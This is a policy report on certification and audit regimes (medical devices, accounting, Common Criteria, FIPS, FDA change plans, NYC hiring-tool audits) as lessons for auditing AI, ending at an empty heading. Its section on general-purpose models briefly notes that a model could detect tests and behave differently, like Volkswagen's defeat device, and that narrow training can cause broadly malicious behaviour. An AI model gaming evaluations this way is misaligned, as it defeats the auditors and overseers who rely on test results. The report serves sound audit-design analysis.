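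The EU repeatedly postponed its deadlines. It first delayed the regulation's start from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. In 2023 it extended the transition for existing devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for riskier devices and the end of 2028 for others. It also extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests in 2022 and 2024, in some cases to the end of 2029. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) concedes that the extensions were "only a short-term solution" and left the structural problems in place.

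A shortage of checkers is only part of the explanation, because manufacturers were also unprepared, and many still seem to be. Of the 52 notified bodies for medical devices in the Austrian institute's survey, only 14 reported that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Even after signing a contract with the manufacturer, most notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to issue a new quality-system certificate, and 41% took more than 18 months when the certificate also covered a product.

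The number of notified bodies is also a poor measure of capacity. By the end of 2025, two of Team-NB's 41 members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates, while half had issued 68 or fewer. Demand then weakened. According to *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the total number of certificates grew by 45% in 2025 after doubling the year before, and notified bodies cut staff for the first time in over a decade. The loss of trained assessors may be the least appreciated drawback of extending deadlines, since extensions give manufacturers a reason to postpone their applications and notified bodies can hardly keep assessors idle in the meantime.

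These numbers don't measure whether patients are safer. Notified bodies had refused 989 applications by February 2026, about 3% of the total. The most common reasons were that the device fell outside the body's designation or that the paperwork was incomplete, so a refusal is weak evidence that a device was dangerous. There is clearer evidence of drawbacks. RAPS cites a study for the Commission by the consultancy EY, which found that more than half of device companies in the EU had reduced their product range in response to the rules.

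The Commission now wants simpler rules. Certificates currently last up to five years. Under the proposal, they would generally have no expiry date, though periodic reviews would continue, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's text. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December.

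### Company accounts

US law has required listed companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. A private standards board writes the accounting rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the company pays a private firm to do the audit. The audit is quick by the standards of aviation and medical devices, since a large company must file its audited accounts within 60 days of the end of its financial year.

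The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in off-the-books partnerships. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from consulting and other services. The large audit firms reviewed one another at that time, and a favourable review of Andersen by Deloitte became public weeks after the bankruptcy.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also replaced the profession's self-regulation with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that sets audit standards and can punish audit firms. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Companies still pay their auditors, but a board committee independent of management now hires them.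 In terms of the earlier inequality, Congress reduced what an auditor loses by annoying a client and raised the chance of exposure.

A public regulator does not guarantee that auditors carry out basic checks. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, supposedly in bank accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade, and Germany had had a public audit regulator since 2016. According to the *Financial Times*, EY for three years did not get confirmation directly from a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to hold much of its cash. Journalists and short sellers without privileged access had been warning about the company for years. The German regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from accepting new audits of public-interest companies.

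The PCAOB's inspections are probably the best public data on auditors in any sector. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", which means that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

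| Audit firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the first four firms, known as the Big Four, was 8% in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reported a rate of 39% across all inspected firms in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they checked in 2025.

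A deficient audit can still have reached the right answer, so the deficiencies at BDO do not mean that a third of its clients published false accounts. The CAQ, which represents the audit industry, counts one restatement of accounts linked to the 312 inspected audits at the six firms (CAQ, 2026). That figure is only partly reassuring, because inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) explains that they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but have no direct access to its management or books.

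The deficiency rates do not describe a typical audit either. Of the 64 KPMG audits that the PCAOB examined in 2025, inspectors chose 48 because they seemed risky and only 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four. The PCAOB reviewed only part of each audit. All eight deficient audits came from the risky group. The lack of deficiencies in the 12 random audits is encouraging, but a true rate as high as 22% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

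The PCAOB also warns against comparing years, because its inspectors look at different things each time. This matters for the Big Four's latest improvement, from 20% to 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) points out that the previous trend would have put them at 14% to 17%, and calculates a one in 14,000 chance that random variation explains the fall. Since the start of 2025 the SEC has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, and the House of Representatives has voted to abolish it. The post suggests that the regulator became more lenient, but says this is speculation. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

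The calculation rules out luck if the method of selection stayed the same, but it cannot show whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient. The measure also looks unstable over a longer period. According to Thomson Reuters, the Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, rose to 26% by 2022 and stayed there in 2023. The quality of audits at such large firms probably did not halve in two years and then triple in the next two, so some of the movement must come from how the PCAOB inspects.

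The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI would follow the PCAOB's model, with final government approval of its standards. Government backing gives such a body authority but also makes it vulnerable. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff in a year, although companies and brokers fund it through fees and Congress had rejected abolishing it. Outsiders judging the 2025 results can't see the draft findings that audit firms disputed, because the law keeps them secret.

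### Public or private assessors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes to work out who should assess advanced AI. Most are American, and they include aircraft certification, company accounts, medical software, radio devices and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. The paper divides each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and records whether public or private bodies did each part.

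Stein and colleagues call an audit "critical" when failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, compliance is expensive to verify and the auditor needs sensitive information. Public bodies did more of the auditing in these cases, and also where a few companies dominated the market. Aviation and nuclear cybersecurity were among the fields where they did the most. Private auditors did most of the audits of accounts and radio devices, which are far too numerous for a government to carry out itself.

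Stein and colleagues derive a three-step procedure from this. A government first asks how critical an audit is; if it is critical, the auditor should be a public body or one that a public body appoints. The government then asks who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access to do the work. This capacity matters most when there are many audits. Finally, the government picks the type of auditor that fits both answers. Company-selected auditors are acceptable only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

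Under the procedure for advanced AI, government would take a direct part in tests of dangerous capabilities that need access to a model's internals or to sensitive information. Private firms under public oversight could handle governance and security audits and simpler black-box tests. Stein and colleagues estimate, as a rough first approximation, that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this.

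Stein and colleagues acknowledge their study's main weakness, which is that it describes who audits but does not measure whether the audits work. Their recommendations therefore assume that existing arrangements suit their sectors, and the 737 MAX gives some reason to doubt this. They place aviation among the regimes where public bodies are heavily involved at every step, but Boeing employees did much of the collecting and judging for the MAX. They also report no major differences between the American regimes and their European counterparts, yet a US government agency reviews high-risk medical devices itself, whereas the EU relies on notified bodies. These two rich jurisdictions chose differently for much the same risks, so criticality alone cannot determine how much public bodies should be involved. The conflicts of interest already described can justify public involvement in the most sensitive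 AI tests, but the nine cases add less support than their number suggests.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Regulators in these sectors can count at least some failures. Airliner crashes are public and investigators recover the wreckage, while a bankruptcy exposes a company's accounts. Such events eventually show which approvals were wrong, although this took about a decade for both PIP and Wirecard. Many AI failures leave no comparable evidence. A regulator that cannot count failures will find it hard to tell whether its auditors are any good, and may end up assessing their paperwork instead, as the PCAOB partly does.

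These products also change more slowly than AI models. An aircraft design takes five years to certify but then flies for decades, and a medical device certificate lasts up to five years. Annual accounts are even easier to audit because they cover a year that has already ended. The 13 to 18 months a notified body takes to certify a device is longer than many AI models stay on the market. Regulators of medical AI have begun to approve some changes in advance, but that approach was built for narrow diagnostic software and may not suit a general-purpose model.

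History, however, favours starting before the science is mature. The US government issued its first type certificate in 1927, when aircraft were still largely wood and fabric. In 1952 Britain certified the Comet, the first jet airliner, and two of them broke up in the air in 1954 because engineers had underestimated metal fatigue in pressurised cabins. American accountants audited listed companies for years before any rule required them to check that a client's inventory existed. They adopted such a rule in 1939, after the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have reported millions of dollars' worth of goods it did not have.

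Certification in these fields began while the science was immature, and the science kept improving afterward. But the lessons came from failures that harmed passengers and investors, and learning them depended on investigators who could establish what had gone wrong. An early AI scheme would likewise need a way to find out which of its certificates were mistaken. The comparison also has some survivorship bias, because schemes that failed early and disappeared are much harder to study.

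The EU set a date after which medical devices could not be sold without a certificate, before it had enough notified bodies to issue the certificates. It then had to choose between device shortages and delay. Its AI Act also relies on notified bodies and has met a similar shortage of them. The device experience suggests that a government can start offering certificates with a few competent auditors, but can't safely require every product to have one while there are so few.

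| | Aircraft (US) | Medical devices (EU) | Company accounts (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | FAA | EU law and European standards | Private board under the SEC; PCAOB for audit methods |
| Who checks | FAA and the manufacturer's authorised staff | Notified bodies | Private audit firms |
| Who pays | Public funds for the FAA; the manufacturer for its own staff | Manufacturer | Audited company |
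| Who supervises the checker | FAA over authorised staff; Congress over the FAA | National authorities | PCAOB, under the SEC |
| Typical time | Five years for the 737 MAX | 13–18 months for most quality-system certificates | Up to 60 days after year-end for large companies |
| Outcome data | One death per 13.7 million boardings worldwide, 2018–2022 | Good counts of certificates, little on patient safety | 8% of inspected Big Four audits deficient in 2025; one restatement across six firms |

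## Certifying software that keeps changing

Makers of security software may have to release a patch within days of learning about a flaw, but an outside check takes months. The bodies that certify security products, encryption modules and medical AI have all had to decide how much a product can change before its certificate stops applying. Their schemes are the closest precedents for certifying AI systems, although most of the products they cover have much narrower uses than a language model.

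### One version in one configuration

Common Criteria is the main international scheme for checking the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smartcards. In July 2025, 35 countries belonged to its arrangement for recognising one another's certificates. US agencies must buy certified products for national security systems, so vendors in that market have little choice but to take part.

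Patel's *SoK* (2026) describes the process from the point of view of a former evaluator at an accredited US laboratory. The vendor chooses and pays a laboratory and writes a "security target", which lists the product's security claims and specifies which part of the product the laboratory will examine. Evaluators set up the product following the vendor's instructions. They then test each claim and search public sources for known vulnerabilities. A national body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

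The tests can be exact. In Patel's example, if the security target lists twelve encryption options, an evaluator tries them one at a time and may find that the product supports only nine. But the prescribed tests rarely cover combinations of features, so they can miss a fault that appears only when two features interact.

Patel says a typical evaluation takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. In Nextgov's *GAO: Common Criteria is not common enough* (2006), a Cisco manager said that 10 to 18 months was common and that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. The same year GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that vendors took about six months to prepare their documents before testing could begin. Ten of the 18 agencies it surveyed complained that the products on the certified list were not the current versions.

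GAO also found benefits. Officials who ran the US scheme told GAO that nearly every evaluation uncovered software flaws and led to two or three fixes on average. These officials had an interest in saying so, and GAO noted that nobody had measured the scheme's effectiveness. But vendors and laboratories also described evaluations that found real faults.

The certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration. When the vendor releases a security patch, a customer can either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with a vulnerability that attackers know about.

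A case involving two network products from the company Ivanti shows how badly the timing can go wrong. The Pentagon's internal watchdog reconstructed it in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–6 October 2023 | The laboratory searches for known vulnerabilities |
| 15 December 2023 | The laboratory finishes its reports |
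| 10 January 2024 | Ivanti discloses two serious flaws, which attackers exploit |
| 19 January 2024 | The US cybersecurity agency orders civilian agencies to act on the flaws |
| 6 February 2024 | The laboratory searches again and partly retests the patched products |
| 8 February 2024 | Ivanti discloses a fifth flaw |
| 23 February 2024 | The US scheme certifies both products |
| 14 May 2024 | The inspector general alerts the scheme |
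| 30 July 2025 | Both products are still on the certified list |

The scheme's policy already ruled out certifying a product with known vulnerabilities. But no rule required officials to search for new ones just before issuing a certificate, and they said they had not heard of the fifth flaw. They have since agreed to make a final search, which seems to require little extra work.

Ivanti marketed one of the products as a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect securely and remotely, but chose to have it tested as a general network device. The laboratory therefore never tested the VPN function. US officials now require vendors to include a product's core feature in the evaluation.

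Withdrawing the certificates was even harder than getting the timing right. Officials argued they had no policy for removing a product from the list, but the inspector general pointed to an existing rule that let them withdraw certificates. When officials finally removed the two versions from 2024, they kept two newer versions they had certified in June 2025.

### Minor and major changes

Common Criteria has a procedure for updates. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from CCDB, the board that maintains the scheme, describes the procedure as it stood that year. The developer writes a report on what it has changed and how the changes affect the evidence behind the certificate. The national body then decides whether the changes are minor or major.

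If the changes to a certified product are minor, the certification body adds the new version to the existing certificate, usually relying on the developer's own tests. If they are major, a laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing any earlier results that still apply, and the body issues a new certificate. Adding a hardware platform outside the certified boundary is probably a minor change if the product connects to it in the same way. Changing the list of claimed security functions is a major change.

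Many changes are hard to classify as minor or major, and CCDB concedes that there is no fixed method for doing so. A bug fix can be either, and several minor changes can add up to a major one. The developer writes the first account of how much has changed, and would have to pay for a new evaluation if the change were judged major.

This maintenance procedure also considers only changes to the product. If attackers discover a new technique, an unchanged product can become unsafe without triggering a review. CCDB provides a separate "re-assessment" for this, but the certificate holder normally requests it, and a holder who expects to fail has a reason not to ask. Some national bodies don't leave the decision to the holder. According to *Chain of trust* (2024), the German and Dutch bodies require a fresh evaluation every 18 months of the oldest certificate in a composite product, such as a smartcard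 built on a separately certified chip.

The best data on how products fare after certification come from *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), which used software to match 5,356 current and archived certificates with the US government's database of vulnerabilities. It found at least one vulnerability for 362 of them, or about 7%. But it could find only 684 of the products in the database, and 362 is more than half of those. The database tends to list products in which somebody has reported a flaw, so the true rate for certified products probably lies between these two shares.

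About 59% of the matched vulnerabilities became public after certification, so evaluators could not have looked them up beforehand. The other 41% were already public. Some of these matches may be harmless, because the vendor might have fixed the flaw or disabled the affected feature in the certified configuration. In a sample checked by hand, about one match in nine was wrong.

Janovsky and colleagues also read 25 maintenance updates issued after a vulnerability was disclosed. One came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. In several others, the argument was that the flaw lay outside the certified boundary, with the reasoning in a confidential report. The procedure keeps certificates formally current, but these cases suggest that it is a poor way to get patches to customers quickly.

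More demanding evaluations may still have some value. Products certified at higher assurance levels had less severe vulnerabilities on average (rank correlation −0.28), but not significantly fewer. Vendors who pay for higher levels may be more careful to begin with, so the correlation does not prove that the extra scrutiny helped.

### The queue for cryptographic modules

After a private laboratory finishes testing a product, the product may still have to wait for a government reviewer. US and Canadian agencies protect sensitive data with encryption modules that meet a standard called FIPS 140. A laboratory tests each module and sends its report to the two governments' joint Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP). If the CMVP accepts the report, it normally issues a certificate valid for five years.

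SafeLogic, a company that sells such modules, reported in *The Post-Shutdown FIPS Validation Queue* that the wait for this review was 7.5 months in May 2013 and 10 months by the US government shutdown that autumn. A new version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, made the delays worse. CMVP acknowledged a "significant backlog" in June 2022. By February 2024, only 19 modules had completed the new review, according to the consultancy Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*.

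The programme responded by offering interim certificates for modules submitted before 2024. According to *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by the testing laboratory atsec, officials reviewed these modules less rigorously, and the certificates last two years instead of five. The option closed in December 2024, when atsec considered the queue much improved. The programme is also automating parts of the review. In *NIST Announces Availability of FIPS 140-3 Interim Validation Option*, Gervis (2024) expected this to make errors in submissions easier to find.

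Sources differ on how long the queue is now. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, written before the old standard's cut-off in September 2026, gives a wait of close to two years before review can begin. It puts the whole process at 18 to 30 months and at least $200,000. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reported in May that the programme had been reducing its backlog. Archer works at SafeLogic, which had just submitted a module of its own.

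Daily snapshots in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* show that the official list fell from 205 modules to 196 between 16 and 22 August 2026. These counts don't measure how long a module waits, which also depends on how quickly reviewers work. A new module behind 200 others would wait 20 weeks if reviewers finished ten a week, but nearly two years if they finished two a week.

A slow review also means that a certified module is older than its certificate date suggests. If the review takes 30 months and the module doesn't change, it will be seven and a half years old when its five-year certificate expires.

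The interim certificate seems a better emergency measure than postponing a deadline, as the EU did when it ran short of notified bodies for medical devices. Buyers got some outside review, and they could see that it was weaker and would expire sooner. But the programme could issue these certificates partly because the laboratories had already tested the modules. An AI scheme with too few testers could not clear its backlog by reviewing the reports less carefully.

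### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach with medical AI and can approve changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for each significant change to a device, but it can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan in its original application. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve such plans in December 2022. The agency published final guidance two years later and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

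Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of such a plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their likely effects.

In the 2019 discussion paper that introduced the idea, the FDA gave the hypothetical example of intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer expects to retrain the software on new data so that it raises fewer false alarms. In the plan, the manufacturer would describe this change, the data it will use and the result that a new version must achieve. The assessment of effects would have to address the risk that software with fewer false alarms also misses more emergencies.

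Suppose the plan requires a new version to detect at least as many emergencies as the old one on an agreed set of patient records, and to raise fewer false alarms. A retrained version that does both can go to hospitals straight away. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer later finds that its software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead. The manufacturer cannot advertise this under the plan and has to apply again, because advertising it would lead doctors to use the software for something the FDA has not reviewed.

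The FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in mid-2025, mostly in radiology, but only a small minority had a change plan, so it is early to judge whether the plans are safe. They clearly reduce the number of applications, but the manufacturer tests each update itself under agreed rules, without the regulator's review. The reliability of this check depends on the quality of the test in the plan. If the agreed patient records contain few children, for example, a version that performs worse on children could pass every time.

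### Products built to pass the test

A test that never changes also lets a dishonest developer build software just to pass it. US doctors could receive government payments for using certified electronic health records, and certification required testing by an accredited outside body. The software had to be able to use standardised drug codes.

The US government alleged that eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors of electronic health records software, typed the 16 drug codes needed for the certification test directly into its software instead of giving it access to the full database. The software handled every code the certifier asked for, so the test result could not show whether the full database was available. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* lists other alleged faults, including unreliable checks for drug interactions.

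Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, exposed the problem in a lawsuit. In 2017 eClinicalWorks and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle the case, of which Delaney received about $30 million. The company also had to pay for five years of independent oversight of its software quality. The settlement included no finding of liability, and the company's chief executive said in Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations* that it had addressed the issues.

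An unpredictable test would have taken little effort here. If the full database held 10,000 codes, a certifier who tested one at random would have had a 99.8% chance of exposing a product that recognized only 16.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat on the emissions tests that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to certify them. In these laboratory tests, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Carmakers ran most of the tests themselves, and the EPA repeated some of them. Volkswagen's software detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

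Researchers at West Virginia University, who were not looking for fraud, found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for over a year, then admitted the deception in September 2015 after the EPA threatened not to certify its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In the US, the company agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion in 2016 and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

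In both cases, the certifier needed a different test more than it needed auditors with better incentives. Back-checks like those that worked in Gujarat would have failed here, because they repeat the same measurement. An honest second tester who asked for the same 16 codes or ran the same pattern on the rollers would have got the same false result. Within days of Volkswagen's exposure, the EPA announced that it would add tests carmakers could not predict, and the EU began to require road tests for new models in 2017. Road tests are less repeatable than laboratory tests because weather and traffic vary, so regulators have to allow a wider margin before they fail a car.

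### Where general-purpose models differ

Common Criteria depends on a fixed version that customers can identify. Patel points out that online services do not fit this, because the vendor runs the only copy and may change it every day. The CV-screening firm from the first section has a further problem, because it rents its language model from another company. The German and Dutch rule for smartcards suggests a partial answer. The model would have its own certificate and expiry date, and the CV tool's certificate would depend on the model's. That would work only if the model's supplier agreed to an outside check and told its customers about every change.

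Deciding which changes are minor is also much harder. An evaluator of a firewall can often trace an edited piece of code to the security functions it affects, but no one can yet do this reliably for changes to a large model's weights. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code without disclosing that it was insecure also made the model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Under a rule like that of Common Criteria, a developer might in good faith have reported that training as a minor change to how the model programs.

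The trigger for re-certifying such models would therefore have to depend on measured behaviour as well as on the developer's description. After each update, the developer could run an agreed set of tests and call the auditor back if any result changed by more than a set amount. This is feasible for behaviour that someone has thought to test, but it would miss changes in other behaviour.

Advance change plans transfer well to AI products with one narrow purpose. The CV firm and its auditor could agree that the firm may retrain the tool every month if the new version shortlists women at no less than 80% of the men's rate and ranks applicants at least as accurately as before. But the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list what an update will change, and the model has no single intended use from which the auditor could work out which tests matter. Patel describes the same difficulty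 for any machine-learning component under Common Criteria, where evaluators test a list of claims one at a time.

Surprise tests suit general-purpose models better, since an auditor can easily write new prompts. They are good at catching a developer who has trained a model on the published questions, but much worse at finding rare faults. If a model does something dangerous in response to one prompt in 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 random prompts has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could also behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's software did, and may do so without anyone having programmed it to. Examining samples of real use would be the equivalent of the road test, but it raises privacy concerns.

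Patel suggests two ways to certify software that keeps changing. A certifier could approve the process that produces each version and spot-check some versions, or it could certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. Certifying a core looks difficult for a language model, which has no obvious core that controls its behaviour. Approving the process is more practical, but it shifts most of the certifier's attention from the product to the organisation, and a buyer would learn little about the version in use unless the spot checks were frequent and unpredictable.

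## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers in the city from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Researchers have collected the published audits, and state auditors have examined the city's enforcement, so New York offers unusually good public evidence on what happens when a law requires AI audits.

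### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score or classify people who have applied for a job or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that this includes early screening as well as final decisions, but not searches for people who have not yet applied. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The department takes this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

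Whether a tool is covered depends partly on how the employer uses it. Suppose two New York employers buy the same CV-screening software. One interviews whoever ranks highest, so it needs an audit. The other says its recruiters give the ranking no more weight than their own reading of each CV, so it doesn't need one. The law has no formal procedure for challenging the second employer's claim.

An auditor is not independent if it works for the employer or the software vendor, helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or has a significant financial interest in either company. Anyone else who exercises "objective and impartial judgment" qualifies. The department does not approve auditors, so the scheme has no accreditation. A vendor can commission an audit of its own tool and share the results with its customers, but each employer remains responsible for having a valid audit.

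The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the results for each group and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also publish the date it started using the tool and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using it on them.

The audit law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, including the city's own, which a different city agency enforces. An audit normally compares evidence with a criterion, so the law requires something closer to an outside evaluation.

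### The impact ratio

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the law's measures with an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance, so the rates are 50% for men and 40% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the ratios are 1 for men and 0.8 for women.

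US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb and does not settle whether an employer has broken the law. The tool in the example just satisfies it. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in six with so few applicants, but the city has set no requirement for statistical significance.

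If another 30 people applied without stating their sex, the auditor would have to report them but leave them out of the rates. The city does not let anyone guess their sex, for example from their first names. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have advanced 40 of 130 women, or 31%, and the women's impact ratio would fall to 0.62. If it advanced all 30 instead, the women's selection rate would be 54%, higher than the men's. The published ratio would be 0.8 in either case.

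Gerchick and colleagues use a general version of this calculation. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s advanced, and x applicants did not give their details, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

These limits are extreme because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group and all get the same result. An auditor might be able to narrow the range by reporting how many of them advanced, but the law does not require this.

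Many tools give a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This method can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the ratio is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report disparities at every point in the range of scores, because employers set their own cut-offs.

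### Why silence does not prove a breach

Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the other companies can know whether they were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a covered tool, may use one but have decided that the law does not apply, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or paid for an audit and then decided that publishing it was too risky. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", and it means that researchers can count only the employers that comply.

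The penalties give employers little reason to publish when in doubt. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published impact ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring one. An employer with a bad result might reasonably prefer to risk the fine, so published audits probably show better results than average. In the distinct reports the students found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

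Later searches found more audits, though still few. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports from 31 organisations. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so comparing the two percentages does not give a compliance rate.

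Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for audit reports because the city keeps no public register. Some employers or auditors had posted a new report at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the old results. The team found 25 reports for 2023 but found 2024 successors for only 13. The other employers may have ignored the yearly deadline or stopped using the tool.

### What the published audits contained

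The 44 reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and, where stated, one type of job. About three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data. The data source was unclear in the rest.

The city allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real records, and it set no requirements for that data so that good practice could develop. Gerchick and colleagues found that some audits used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. Random scores are the same on average for every group, regardless of how the tool would have scored real people.

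An audit based on real records may combine data from several employers, and an employer may rely on it if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same calculations. This may be legal, but an applicant rejected by one of these companies would learn little from its audit about how that company used the tool.

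Missing personal details were the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios they could check might be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption described above. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing details had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, which seems more realistic.

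Even without this adjustment, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the students' sample, in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each report in that sample contained about 30 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 70% of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio in a long table is therefore weak evidence that a tool is biased, particularly when the group is small.

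The auditors also disagreed about how to calculate impact ratios. The law compares each group's rate with that of the group with the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Few criteria in AI auditing are as precise as this one, so the disagreement is a bad sign for attempts to audit vaguer qualities such as transparency or safety culture. Including a worked example for small groups in the rules might have prevented much of it.

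Some companies claimed far more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' details were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Clients are unlikely to publish audits they fail, so this does not prove that the auditor was lenient.

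Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring. The team published its data and code, so others can check the counts.

Gerchick and colleagues report that many of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed for a 2024 study had serious trouble getting the data they thought they needed. The auditors also worried that the law's loose wording would let less scrupulous people choose favourable data. Wright and colleagues trace the access problem partly to the city's limited jurisdiction. New York can regulate employers in the city, but most of them rent their tools from vendors based elsewhere, and neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the vendor's training data or how the tool works.

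### Enforcement

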